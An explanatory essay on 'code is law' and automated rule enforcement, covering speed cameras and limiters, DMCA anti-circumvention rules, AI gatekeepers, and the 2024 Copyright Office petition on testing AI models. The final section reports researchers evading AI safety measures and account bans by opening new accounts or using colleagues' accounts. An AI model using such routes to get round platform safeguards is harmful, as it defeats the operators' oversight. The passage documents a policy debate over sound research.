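# "Code is law" and safety rules that AI systems enforce automatically

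## What "code is law" means and why it was thought a problem

"Code is law" is a slogan from the study of internet regulation. It means that a computer system's software and hardware control what people can do there, much as statutes regulate behavior elsewhere. The American law professor Lawrence Lessig made the phrase famous in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. In *The Law of the Horse*, an article that previewed the book, Lessig (1999) defined code as the software and hardware that make cyberspace what it is, including the rules and instructions embedded in them. He also called it architecture, comparing it to walls and doors.

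Lessig was arguing against the belief, common among internet enthusiasts in the mid-1990s, that no government could control life online. John Perry Barlow, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties on the internet, told governments in a 1996 declaration that they had no sovereignty there. Lessig thought this freedom came from the way the internet was engineered, and that engineers could take it away. In *On liberty in cyberspace*, he explained that the internet's basic protocols carried data without identifying the sender or the contents, which made it hard to trace or censor users. But companies that wanted to know who their customers were could add identification systems on top of these protocols, and the police could use those systems equally well.

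Another law professor, Joel Reidenberg, had already made much of this argument. In *Lex Informatica*, Reidenberg (1997) argued that technical capabilities and design choices impose rules on everyone who uses a network, and that even users' own settings create local default rules. He advised policymakers to understand such rules and encourage them. His title plays on *lex mercatoria*, the customs that governed trade among medieval merchants. Kaminski (2023) emphasizes that the people and institutions that make these technical rules are outside the legal system. Katyal (2022) calls Reidenberg's theory the backbone of Lessig's book, to which Lessig added a simpler scheme and much more alarm.

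### Four constraints on a smoker

Lessig's scheme identifies what constrains a person who wants to do something. *Code version 2.0* (Lessig, 2006), the revised edition of the book, uses smoking as an example. When he wrote, the law barred American shops from selling cigarettes to anyone under eighteen and banned smoking on aircraft. Social norms also constrain smokers, and Lessig thought they did so more strongly than law. A smoker asks before lighting up in someone else's car but need not ask at a picnic, and the police enforce neither custom. The market constrains smokers through price and the range of cigarettes on sale. The fourth constraint is architecture, which here means the design of the cigarette. Nicotine makes the habit hard to drop, a strong smell limits where people can smoke, and a smokeless cigarette lets them smoke in more places.

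The four constraints act on the smoker together. They also affect one another, which a state can use. A legislature that wants less smoking can ban it, but it can also tax cigarettes, fund campaigns that make smoking shameful, or order manufacturers to change the product. Lessig was most interested in the last method, because a government that regulates through design may never have to admit that it has made a rule.

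Cohen (2023) rightly calls this a "simple, flat taxonomy". Its four categories are hardly separate, since markets rest on the law of property and contract, as Lessig concedes. The scheme is still useful for one purpose, which is asking the same questions about a person who sets a limit in software as about a person who drafts a statute.

### Stopping an act and punishing it

Lessig distinguishes constraints that take effect after someone acts from those that take effect up front. His example is an air-conditioned house left empty while a neighbour is away for the weekend. Trespass law and neighbours' disapproval punish a break-in afterwards, while a locked door obstructs the attempt itself. He adds that for most people the difference disappears, because they would never consider burgling a neighbour, so law and custom restrain them in advance too. But law and custom restrain only people who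 know about them, whereas a lock stops a thief who has never noticed it.

Architecture, such as a lock, also takes effect without anyone operating it and continues until someone stops it. Laws depend on police, prosecutors and courts, any of whom can decline to act, and Lessig describes law, norms and markets as "constraints checked by judgment". He illustrates the difference with nuclear missiles. In the original American design, a crew in each silo had to carry out the order to launch, on pain of court martial, and when the army tested the system it found the crews unreliable. A single button on the president's desk, wired to every missile, would be more dependable, but it would also remove the last people who could refuse.

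Prevention can still be the better method. A penalty is little use against harm that nobody can undo, and Lessig says he would fully support code that stopped drunk drivers. But when code prevents an act, there is no trial at which someone could justify the act or challenge the rule. A court trying a trespasser, for example, can hear that he broke in to put out a fire, or that the rule itself is a bad one.

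### How software differs from a wall

Lessig treated software as one kind of architecture, but James Grimmelmann (2005) argued in *Regulation by Software* that it is a separate kind of constraint, defined by being automated, immediate and plastic. Walls and locks are also automated and immediate. Plasticity, the freedom to make something do almost anything, is more typical of law.

Automation means that once the programmer has finished, no person takes part in any decision. Each further decision then costs almost nothing; Grimmelmann estimated that a thousand-dollar computer of the time could carry out perhaps a hundred million billion operations in its useful life. This low cost makes perfect enforcement, the detection or prevention of every breach of a rule, feasible. Automation also removes discretion, an official's power to decide how, or whether, a rule applies in a particular case.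 Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a limit of 55 miles an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, which require someone to weigh the circumstances. According to Grimmelmann, software applies only rules. Even a precise legal rule normally leaves a little discretion, because a person has to decide the facts before applying it and can decide them leniently, but a program applies its rule without that step. A judge who sees an absurd result can also make an exception, whereas a programmer may know only that the program is running and not that its rule is working badly.

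Immediacy means that the program prevents the forbidden act, whereas a court would punish it afterwards. The program therefore has to use only the information available at that moment, and only the kinds its programmer thought relevant. Nobody can plead special circumstances before the decision takes effect. If someone later persuades the programmer, she can change the rule only for future cases.

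People also cannot ignore a rule in software, whereas they often ignore law, and often to everyone's benefit. Grimmelmann gives the example of whaling crews, who had their own customs about which ship owned a harpooned whale, and these varied with the species and the hunting gear. The law could leave the crews alone until somebody complained. A program applies its rule whether or not anyone complains. If it allots something to the wrong person, the parties have to correct the mistake themselves, if the program gives them a way to.

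Plasticity means that a programmer can implement any policy she can state precisely. Grimmelmann imagines a virtual vending machine that refuses to serve anyone who has ever hit or shaken another vending machine, a rule no wall could enforce. Legal rules tend to blur as they multiply, because the officials who apply them meet ambiguities and conflicts, but software rules can stay exact however intricate they become. They can also become too intricate to understand. Grimmelmann's example is Deep Blue, a chess computer whose programmers played worse chess than it did and could not have explained why it gave up a pawn. Someone who faces a program like that may be able to find out what it allows only by trying.

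Plasticity also helps attackers. In the programming language C, typing one equals sign instead of two has opened security holes in operating systems. An intruder who gets through such a hole can replace the rule with her own. Physical structures such as highways can also fail, but nobody can hack them into destroying themselves.

Grimmelmann concluded that software regulates some activities well and others badly. He thought it worked well for online auctions and electronic stock exchanges, where the rules are simple and widely understood, but had doubts about using it to restrict the copying of films and music. Whether software is suitable depends largely on whether the task needs exact rules and how much damage a sudden failure would do.

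### Two claims in one slogan

Everyone in this debate agrees that code constrains people. *Code Is Law, Or Is It?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objected that the word "law" has little meaning when used so abstractly, and that the slogan had become a way for specialists to remind one another that code is important. Door locks also constrain people, so constraint alone does not explain why software companies are a greater worry.

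Lessig's second claim was that rules in code tend to escape the public debate through which people make and repeal laws. This claim made the slogan a warning, though some builders of smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement's terms automatically) later took the slogan as a recommendation. Code can constrain people and still be open to debate, as a speed bump is. A speed bump slows every driver who crosses it, but, as Lessig remarks, no one thinks it is there by accident. Residents know that the council put it there and can campaign to have it removed.

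His contrary example comes from American housing. Until 1948, property deeds could forbid sale to buyers of a particular race, and by one estimate a quarter of the properties in south Chicago excluded African Americans. When the Supreme Court struck these clauses down, local governments turned to design, putting highways without easy crossings between neighbourhoods and using railway tracks as dividing lines. The racial purpose was explicit in the deeds, where a court could strike it out, but the highways had a similar effect and looked like ordinary features of the landscape. Lessig observes that people afterwards described the remaining segregation as a matter of individual choice.

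Lee Tien saw a slower danger in this kind of regulation. Norms such as privacy develop as people use new technologies and argue about them, so a government that shapes the technology can distort the norm. Grimmelmann repeats Tien's example of the telephone booth. A door on the booth strengthens the caller's claim to privacy under American constitutional law, yet few people would recognize an order to build booths without doors as a rule about privacy.

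Lessig's main online example was America Online (AOL), then the world's largest internet provider. When the first edition of his book appeared, an AOL chat room could hold no more than 23 people. The company could write to every member at once, but members had no place where they could all gather, so they could not easily organise a protest against, say, the latest prices. Lessig said he was not accusing AOL of anything, and its engineers may have had technical reasons for the limit. Whatever the reasons, the limit made it hard for members to get together and demand a change to code that they could not change themselves.

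Secrecy also affects how far a rule escapes public argument. Lessig distinguishes open code, whose workings an expert can inspect, from closed code, whose workings an outsider can only guess at. His example is Carnivore, a program the FBI meant to use to search e-mail traffic for messages to or from a named suspect. A judge had to approve each search, and the program was supposed to leave everyone else's messages alone. But the government's contract allowed the supplier to keep its code secret, so the public had to take the FBI's word that the program collected only what the judge had allowed. Lessig wants code to be open to inspection where citizens have a right to know how the state is acting, as when it searches their mail or counts their votes. He sees no reason why Walmart, for example, should publish the program that calculates change at its tills.

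### Whether people can simply leave

The libertarian objection is that a program, unlike a government, cannot keep anyone in. Cato Unbound (2009), an online magazine, marked the tenth anniversary of Lessig's book with a debate in which the policy analyst Adam Thierer wrote, "With code, escape is possible." He argued that law locks people in, while users who dislike a program can go elsewhere or write a better one. His best evidence was AOL, which had opened up its closed service years before to try to keep customers who could leave for the open web. He added that copy protection on music had failed and that anonymity was still the norm online. The journalist Declan McCullagh argued that Congress had a poor record on technology, so it made little sense to entrust the design of the internet to politicians.

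An earlier version came from the law professor David Post, who argued that each online space offers a set of rules, people pick the set they like, and the spaces have to compete for users. Lessig grants that this describes a good deal of life online and works well for many things, such as the design of toothpaste, which nobody wants to vote on. But people can lose a lot by leaving. Someone who has spent months in an online game building a character and making friends cannot take the friends to another game, and often cannot take the property either. On some matters a right to leave is also not enough, since a government that told its citizens to emigrate if they disliked its laws would be a tyranny.

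In the 2009 debate on Cato Unbound, Lessig added that most people never try to get around controls, and that small ones, applied consistently, are enough to steer them, as a wire fence is enough for cows. Jonathan Zittrain, another law professor in the debate, agreed that when a few skilled users get past a block, that does not help the majority, who accept it and move on.

Lessig's main answer, though, was that governments can regulate code and so stop people from escaping the rules. In 2000 a French court ordered the American company Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, which French law forbade. Yahoo replied that the internet had no borders. But firms had by then developed ways to tell where a user was, and the court estimated that these could identify over 90 per cent of French users. Lessig concluded that a state can put pressure on the few companies that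 write the code instead of pursuing millions of users. Somebody will therefore choose the rules in any event, and Lessig asked whether the public would have a role in that choice or leave it to the coders.

Thierer had the stronger argument about the forecasts. Lessig admitted that the digital identity certificates he had expected everywhere had not arrived. He credited campaigners with preventing his darker predictions from coming true, which may be right but is hard to test. Lessig's case is stronger on the principle, because whether people can escape a rule depends on the particular system and the time, and AOL's decline doesn't show that they could escape one that binds every supplier. He never really answered McCullagh's point. Lessig writes that courts cannot make these choices and that Congress, as it stands, should not, which leaves the public with a role but no institution through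 which to carry it out. Mayer-Schonberger (2008), in *Demystifying Lessig*, makes a different criticism, that Lessig himself relies too heavily on market choices and looks at outcomes where he should look at process.

Safety rules complicate the objection further. A chat room does people little harm if they can leave it, but a filter against weapon-making has little effect if users can go elsewhere, since determined weapon-makers will be among the first to go. Whoever writes such a rule therefore has a reason to stop people from leaving, either by binding every supplier or by punishing circumvention (getting round a technical restriction). Once people can't leave, the right to go elsewhere no longer justifies keeping the rule in private hands.

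### AI gatekeepers and five questions

An AI gatekeeper is an AI system that checks requests or actions against rules and blocks those that fail, with no person deciding each case. Many gatekeepers rely on a classifier, an automated system that sorts inputs into classes, here allowed and blocked. A safety specification states what the gatekeeper must allow and what it must prevent, and developers train a model on examples until its answers match the specification closely enough. Some errors remain, and engineers call an error a false positive when the system wrongly treats a permitted act as forbidden. Such a gatekeeper is automated and immediate in Grimmelmann's sense, but it fits the rest of his account less well. He assumed that a programmer settles in advance how the program will treat every input, and in 2005 he could fairly say that computers were bad at ordinary language. Today's models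 read and write it fluently, so a developer can give one a loosely worded standard instead of an exact rule. However, nobody has written down the rule the trained model actually applies, and its developers may be no better able to explain a refusal than Deep Blue's programmers were to explain why it lost a pawn.

How much of Lessig's worry carries over to a given system depends on the answers to five questions.

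1. Who wrote the rule? A legislature answers to voters and a company to its owners and customers. Lessig worried most about the mixture, in which a government has a private designer impose a limit and the people who run into it cannot tell whom to blame.

2. Who can read it? A statute may be public while the rule that actually stops people sits in closed code. With a trained model, publishing the specification does not settle the matter either, because the model may have learned something a little different.

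3. Who can grant an exception? The missile crews could, in effect, by refusing. Some systems have an override, a way for a user or official to proceed although the system objects. Others offer only an appeal afterwards, which is no help to someone who needed to act at the time.

4. What happens to people who get round it? They may suffer nothing, lose an account or face prosecution, since some laws make circumvention an offence in itself. Thierer's argument is worth a good deal in the first case and almost nothing in the last.

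5. How was it changed when it proved wrong? Somebody has to notice the error, and Grimmelmann gives reasons to think that the programmer often will not. Then somebody with the power to change the rule has to want to. AOL did eventually raise the limit on its chat rooms, from 23 people to 36, and its members had no vote on either number.

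## Speed limits: what changes when every breach is caught

A speed limit looks like the easiest kind of law to turn into code, because a program can compare a car's speed with the limit. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested whether it is that simple in an experiment they presented in 2013 under the title "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?". They asked 52 programmers to write software that would read the record of a car journey and issue speeding tickets.

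### One commute and 52 programs

The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), they received data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a hand-compiled set of speed limits. They had two weeks to write their programs. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". Other students got a more detailed written specification, checked by a computer scientist and a lawyer, and the researchers also talked one group through it.

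The journey lasted about an hour, and the students did not collaborate. The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post on the experiment. Two years later, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, by the same four researchers (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), put the possible total at over 500 tickets for the trip, on a route where drivers met at most two police cars a day and often none. Programs that issued far more tickets than a police officer would came especially from the students who had to follow the letter of the law.

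Much of the disagreement was over whether a driver who stays above the limit for a minute, while a sensor keeps measuring, has committed one offence or dozens. An officer with a radar gun never faces that question. The students also had to decide whether a long stretch of speeding was worse than a short one, and whether to allow a few miles an hour of leeway. Hills pushed the Prius over the limit even when its cruise control was set to exactly that speed, so a program without leeway would have fined a driver who was trying to comply.

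The figure of 500 tickets is less alarming than it sounds, because it depends on how often the sensor took a reading. At one reading a second, 500 tickets would amount to little more than eight minutes above the limit. The experiment also used one car, one journey and students untrained in law, so it cannot show how much real enforcement systems would differ. A police force that tested its software would presumably notice 500 tickets. But a single trial is enough to show that a numerical rule can still leave programmers with policy decisions, which the students made without guidance from any legislator.

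The researchers drew the same lesson. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report of their talk, they warned against handing this kind of coding to outside contractors and advised keeping the code open to inspection. They had also asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who was willing if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

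Legal advice may help less than one would hope. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) had fifteen teams turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that would tell ordinary people how the law applied to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave wrong advice and made the law seem stricter than it is, without noticing. Bankruptcy law is much vaguer than a speed limit, and an experienced lawyer might have done better than a student. Still, errors that make the law stricter are worrying in software that punishes people.

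### The leniency inside a speed camera

Speed cameras in actual use are more forgiving than the strictest students. In Washington, D.C., they issue a citation only when a car is more than 11 miles an hour over the limit. Whoever set that threshold built in the kind of leniency an officer might show, and it applies to every driver.

*Data Enforced* (2021) examined one of these cameras, on a road with a limit of 50 and therefore a citation threshold of 61. Before the camera arrived, about 5 per cent of passing cars were going fast enough to get a citation. That share fell to 2.2 per cent in the camera's first month and to below 1 per cent after a year. The average speed at this site settled at 50 rather than near 61.

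Slower traffic saves lives. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) cites research in which fixed cameras could cut fatal and injury crashes on main urban roads by 47 per cent. Seattle reports a smaller gain from its own program, with 18 per cent fewer crashes injuring pedestrians and cyclists at 17 camera sites and 5 per cent fewer on adjacent stretches. Anyone who wants the law to tolerate some speeding has to consider the injuries that enforcement could prevent.

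Fixed cameras also fall far short of perfect enforcement. They are expensive, and drivers brake for them and then speed up again, which traffic researchers call the kangaroo effect. The 2026 paper proposes using smartphones to estimate the speed of passing vehicles, identify them and report them automatically. If that became common, drivers could no longer count on reaching a stretch of road without a camera.

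### The case for letting some breaches pass

Some lawyers would regret the loss of those gaps. *The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) starts from the fact that laws go out of date as societies change. People tend to break rules they find unfair, and when many do, officials learn that something may be wrong with the rule. Some offenders end up in court, where a judge can reinterpret the rule or occasionally strike it down. If technology makes breaches impossible, officials miss the warning and judges see fewer of the cases through which law develops. The rule stays the same while public opinion changes, and people eventually lose respect for both the rule and the legal system.

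A traffic example shows how the warning might work. *Speed Limit* (2023) discusses an Italian road where a large proportion of drivers broke the limit by a wide margin, and argues that such figures should prompt the authorities to review the limit. If the road has had few crashes, they might raise it. If the limit is needed for some other reason, they should enforce it more intensively. On this view, mass disobedience justifies an inquiry, but the drivers may still be wrong.

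Catching every breach also raises the average punishment unless penalties are cut. Hartzog and colleagues think legislators probably drafted many laws assuming that enforcement would take a lot of work, so most breaches would go unpunished. *Speed Limit* notes that where police cannot watch a road closely, authorities usually set a heavy penalty to deter people. Suppose that police catch one speeding trip in a hundred and the fine is $200. A driver who speeds regularly then pays an average of $2 per speeding trip. A system that caught every trip would raise this to $200 without anyone voting for a harsher law. To keep the average punishment the same, the legislature would have to cut the fine to $2.

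Breaking the limit is also sometimes right, just as trespassing can be right when someone breaks in to put out a fire. Custers imagines a camera catching a driver who is taking his wife to give birth just after her waters have broken. A court could cancel the fine once he explained, but the camera could not. In *Automated law enforcement*, the law professor von Ungern-Sternberg (2025) adds whistleblowing to the breaches a society may want to keep possible.

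Von Ungern-Sternberg also values law as an order that people mostly follow voluntarily and on trust. Hartzog and colleagues go further, arguing that people whom a machine forces to comply are no longer law-abiding, because they have not chosen to obey. This is the weakest of the arguments when a breach endangers someone else, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a driver's freedom to choose whether to slow down.

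Hartzog and colleagues invoke the civil disobedience of Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King, and ask what would have become of it under perfect surveillance and enforcement. Their argument needs to distinguish catching a breach from preventing it. King broke laws openly and went to jail for it, so a system that caught him every time would not have stopped him, but one that made the act impossible would have. Hartzog made a similar point at the 2013 conference, where he called perfect prevention even more of a problem than perfect enforcement.

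Custers describes detection and prevention separately but blames both for depriving lawmakers of warnings they need. On the roads, the two have opposite effects. Cameras that caught every speeding car would show the authorities everywhere that drivers ignore the limit, which is much better information than traffic police ever collected. Devices that held every car to the limit would leave no violations to record, whether or not the limit was sensible.

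### How far law resembles evolution

Custers compares law to a species to explain why it needs breaches. Sexual reproduction and mutation create genetic variation, natural selection favours the variants that suit the environment, and species with more variation tend to survive better. In law, he thinks, the variation comes from disobedience, cases that prosecutors drop and judges' discretion. Legislatures and courts then select among the variants, and a legal system survives by keeping the public's support. His main example is blasphemy law, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s and a good number later repealed.

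Custers says that most mutations are harmful and that evolution need not mean improvement, so he isn't claiming that breaches are usually good. But his comparison fails in two ways. First, mutations occur whether or not they would help the organism, whereas drivers speed because they want to arrive sooner, so a count of speeding cars reflects what drivers want but not what the people who live beside the road want. Second, an animal passes a mutation on to its offspring, but the law stays the same after a breach unless an official decides to change it.

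Custers himself gives officials that role, so his argument is about what they can find out, and it doesn't need the biology. Under perfect enforcement, a traffic authority could still learn from crash statistics and complaints, and by trying different limits on similar roads. Legislatures also often change laws without waiting for people to break them. Custers reports that the Netherlands amends its laws every five years on average.

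The argument is much stronger for people whom the legislature ignores. Custers's examples are apartheid in South Africa and racial segregation in the United States, where the procedures for changing the rules were as unfair as the rules. People who suffered under those rules often had to disobey them before anyone would negotiate.

His modest remedy is to give any right to depart from the law to enforcement officers, as a right not to enforce it. He doesn't want citizens to have a right to break the law, which he calls an oxymoron. Officers would have to explain each decision not to enforce a rule, and software could record their reasons so that they treated similar cases alike.

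### Who gets let off

The strongest reply is that officers are not equally lenient with every driver. American police can reduce a speeding fine by writing down a lower speed than they measured, and in Florida nearly a third of speeding citations are for exactly nine miles an hour over the limit. Research on whether officers favour drivers by race or sex has produced mixed results, which vary between police departments. But drivers who get the full fine seldom know that another driver's fine was reduced, so they cannot object. Hartzog and colleagues accept that more consistent, automated decisions could reduce this kind of bias.

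Washington's cameras show that a system can be lenient without an officer choosing who benefits. Every driver gets the same allowance of 11 miles an hour. The allowance is crude because it helps an impatient driver as much as the couple on their way to the maternity ward, and it doesn't help the couple at all if they are driving at 70. That seems a fair trade-off for everyday speeding, as long as a court can still hear unusual cases.

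An older reply comes from Ulysses Grant, who said in his 1869 inaugural address that strict enforcement was the most effective way to get a bad law repealed. When police punish only a few offenders, everyone else can ignore the rule, including those with the influence to change it. Blasphemy law may have survived this way. Once prosecutions stopped, almost nobody had an urgent reason to demand repeal, and the offence remained in law, where a prosecutor could revive it.

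Traffic cameras offer a partial test. In Arlington, Texas, campaigners against red-light cameras collected more than 11,000 signatures to force a public vote, and 59 per cent of voters backed a ban in 2015, according to Hartzog and colleagues. The Iowa senate voted to ban traffic enforcement cameras in 2018. Custers calls this a statewide ban, but the newspaper report he cites covers only the senate's vote. He says supporters of the ban argued that drivers deserved "a sporting chance" of getting away with violations.

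Strict enforcement did rouse the voters, as Grant would have expected, but they opposed the cameras and left the traffic rules alone. Perhaps they thought the rules were right but liked having some leeway. They could act only because they knew who had put up the cameras and could object by voting. People caught by rules in software often don't know who set the rules and have no vote on them, and Custers adds that they may not know which country's courts could hear a complaint.

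### When AI agents do the enforcing

Hartzog and colleagues propose a general safeguard, which they call inefficiently automated law enforcement. They divide enforcement into detecting a possible offence (surveillance), deciding guilt (analysis) and carrying out the punishment (action). Whoever automates one stage should deliberately keep people, and their slowness, in the others. If cameras detect offences, for instance, a person should review what they flag, and if a computer issues fines, a person should hear the appeals.

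The safeguard has two weaknesses, and the people who proposed it describe one of them. People tend to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect it is malfunctioning (automation bias), so a reviewer may approve whatever appears on the screen. The other weakness is that a reviewer with too many cases has little time to consider leniency. Custers cites research on number-plate readers, which produce so many alerts that police frequently turn them off.

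People will be tempted to automate the review as well. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) considers a future in which AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little or no supervision, write, interpret and enforce law. Kolt expects their superhuman capacity for enforcement to strengthen institutions based on the rule of law in some ways and undermine them in others. Legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle, and easier for the agents to reshape. This is a forecast about systems more capable than people at most mental work, and Kolt does not say when they will arrive. Police and courts have always had to ignore most minor offences for lack of staff, and the more immediate worry is that cheap agents able to read the evidence and decide cases would remove that limit well before they were superhuman.

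Agents might also be more lenient than cameras. Custers suggests that a system that learns from data could learn to recognise and excuse a dash to hospital, and researchers have begun to test whether AI models bend rules as human judges do. But an agent's exceptions would be harder to check than a camera's threshold. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that a programmer is the sole lawgiver of the universe he creates, and comments that programmers are now starting to cede this authority to agents. When a West Point student's program issued hundreds of tickets, the researchers could ask the student why, but if an agent had worked out the rule for itself, they might find nobody who had decided on it. Voters in Arlington could also get rid of their cameras, and proposals to make AI enforcement permanent would remove that option.

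### Cars that warn and cars that refuse

A car can also enforce the speed limit itself, and lawmakers have tried two designs. The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 has required speed assistance in new models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The system gets the limit from road signs, digital maps or both, and alerts a driver who exceeds it, for example by sounding a warning or pushing back against the accelerator. Under the regulation, the system must not affect the driver's ability to go faster. Drivers can switch it off, but it comes on again the next time they start the car.

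Morse (2018) observes in *Government-to-Robot Enforcement* that law is usually enforced against individual offenders. The European rule instead puts the duty on manufacturers, so it reaches every driver of a new car without accusing anyone. Legislators made the rule publicly, and anyone can read it. Drivers can override the system on the spot, for an emergency or for no reason, and the system does not penalize them, though the police can still fine them for speeding.

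The override also protects drivers from the system's own mistakes. In their experiment paper, Shay, Hartzog and colleagues imagined a robotic car crawling down a freeway at 15 miles an hour because a repair crew had forgotten to remove an electronic construction sign. A European driver whose car misreads a sign can override the limit by pressing the accelerator. But drivers who ignore warnings can do the same at any time, and they probably include the most dangerous people on the road.

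Some American states have therefore chosen a stricter device for a much smaller group. In 2025 Virginia passed a law that lets courts require drivers convicted of serious speeding offences to fit a limiter, which keeps the car from exceeding the posted limit. The law makes tampering with the device a crime, and was to take effect in July 2026. Washington State passed its own version the same year, starting in January 2029, for drivers whose licences it has suspended over reckless or excessive speeding. As of late 2026, neither scheme has a long record, whereas the European rule has applied to all new cars for more than two years.

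The case for prevention is stronger here than for drivers in general, because these people have already shown that ordinary penalties don't deter them. At least in Virginia, the arrangement also resembles what Hartzog and colleagues recommend, since a judge hears the case before a machine carries out the order. And it does little damage to the warnings Custers wants to preserve, because other drivers can still exceed a badly chosen limit and the traffic authority can still see them doing it.

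A limiter on every car would take that information away, and any mistake in its map or its reading of a sign would bind all drivers at once. Even for convicted speeders, a legislature has to decide what the device should do in an emergency or at a sign that someone forgot to remove. If drivers may override the device, the legislature must also decide how often they may do so and who will check their reasons.

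## Copyright: digital locks and YouTube's automatic claims

American copyright law has protected digital locks since 1998, when Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Section 1201 generally makes it unlawful to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. Virginia similarly punishes drivers who tamper with a speed limiter, and lawmakers who want 3D printers to block the printing of guns have proposed making it an offence to circumvent the block.

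Copyright is harder to turn into code than a speed limit, because whether someone may copy a work often depends on the reason. American law permits fair use, which judges assess by weighing the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much was copied and the effect on the work's market. The same thirty seconds of a film might be lawful in a review and unlawful in a shoe advertisement, and a program that examines only the clip cannot distinguish between these uses. Copyright owners nevertheless use software to lock discs, games and devices, and they get platforms such as YouTube to compare uploads with their catalogues.

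### Locks with a law behind them

Suppose a lecturer owns a DVD and wants to copy a short extract for a class on film editing. The copying may well be fair use, but the disc's encryption blocks her just as it would block a pirate. Under ordinary copyright law alone, she could use software to remove the encryption and plead fair use if the studio sued. But Section 1201 makes breaking the lock a separate wrong, so a good defence for the copying may not excuse the way she obtained the copy.

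Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether section 1201 applies without copyright infringement. In 2004 one court refused to apply it to a garage-door remote, because opening one's own garage infringes nobody's copyright. In a 2010 case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, another court held that the ban applies whether or not any infringement follows. A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and someone who breaks locks wilfully for profit risks up to five years in prison for a first offence.

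The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that Congress wanted to support copyright owners who used digital locks, because digital technology lets people make near-perfect copies quickly and distribute them on a vast scale. A lock is not much use to a film studio if anyone may lawfully break it. But the statute protects locks that manufacturers design for any product containing copyrighted software, which now includes tractors, cars and medical devices. The head of the Copyright Office told Congress in 2015 that consumers were unhappy that copyright law stood in the way of repairing their own cars and farm equipment.

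Lessig worried about this mixture of public and private rule-making. Congress wrote the prohibition, but manufacturers decide what it covers in practice by choosing what to lock. Outsiders may have to break a lock to read the code behind it. One current exemption lets people do this to check whether a device contains open-source software used in breach of its licence.

### Permission that lasts three years

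Congress foresaw that locks would obstruct lawful uses, so it wrote some permanent exemptions into the Act and created a procedure for adding temporary ones, which it called a "fail-safe". Every three years the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, considers petitions from the public and advises the Librarian of Congress. The Librarian can then suspend the ban for particular classes of works and users until the next round.

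According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), the petitioner must present evidence that the ban will more likely than not obstruct lawful uses of a particular class of works during the next three years. The Register also weighs five factors, including the effects on teaching and research and on the market for the works. She must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Department of Commerce, but she does not have to take its advice.

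The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions. In 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen, including exemptions for teachers who use film clips, blind readers who use assistive technology on e-books, and owners who repair their own vehicles. One of the new exemptions was for people who repair food-preparation machines in shops and restaurants. They can break the lock without violating section 1201, but a separate part of the statute bans the sale of tools for doing so, and the three-yearly procedure cannot lift that ban.

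Some of the refused requests differed only slightly from what was already allowed. Teachers at accredited non-profit universities may copy high-quality film clips for their courses, and a group of educators asked for the same right for online courses run by commercial or unaccredited organisations. An opponent ridiculed the request by citing a course on fairy witchcraft. NTIA (2024) replied that Arizona State University taught "Ancient Magic and Witchcraft" and George Mason University taught "Zombies", and that both courses would seem to qualify already. It warned against making the exemption depend on opinions about what is worth teaching. The Register still recommended against the extension.

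Exemptions can also be hard to read. The Organization for Transformative Works, which represents fans who make remix videos, asked the Office to restate an existing exemption in the plainer words of an earlier version. The Office treated this as a request for a new exemption, which meant three rounds of comments, and the organisation did not pursue it. NTIA thought this process was a heavy burden for a change of wording, and suggested that the Office could at least confirm in an FAQ that the two versions meant the same thing.

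An exemption ends if nobody asks to renew it. Until 2024, one exemption allowed players with physical disabilities to bypass the locks on video games to use a different controller. Nobody filed a petition to renew it, so the Register did not recommend keeping it, although nobody had argued that disabled players no longer needed it.

Even so, the procedure does more than most private systems for people who object to a rule in code. It is public, officials give written reasons, and in 2024 they held three days of hearings. It is also slow. The Office opened the 2024 round in June 2023 and the exemptions took effect sixteen months later, which is a long wait for someone who needs to repair a tractor.

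### The request to test AI models

The hardest request in 2024 was Jonathan Weiss's petition for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models, the kind that produce text or images, to research their biases. The Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for the legal protection of security researchers, and a group of academics then widened the request. *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), the council's letter about their meeting with the Office, records their support for an exemption for good-faith research into whether AI is trustworthy, "not limited to security or safety".

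That phrase matters because an exemption for security research already existed. It plainly protects someone who looks for a hole that would let an intruder steal data. Researchers were less sure that it protected someone who tests whether a model discriminates by race or will produce sexual images of real people. They also reported that companies' terms of service forbade them to bypass safety measures, and that they feared lawsuits and losing their accounts. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office stressing the value of such research.

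The Register agreed that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but she recommended refusing the exemption because she thought section 1201 was not the obstacle to it. The U.S. Copyright Office reached this conclusion after examining three supposed locks.

The password system on a user account is a standard example of an access control, and hacking through it could break the law. But the researchers described opening new accounts after a ban, or using a colleague's. Most district courts have held that someone who enters a valid password has not circumvented an access control, even if the company never wanted that person to have the password.

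Another measure was the rate limit, which stops a user who sends too many requests in a short time. Under the statute, an access control requires a person to supply information or apply some process to get in, whereas a rate limit only requires the person to wait. OpenAI's own documentation explained how to space out requests to stay within the limit.

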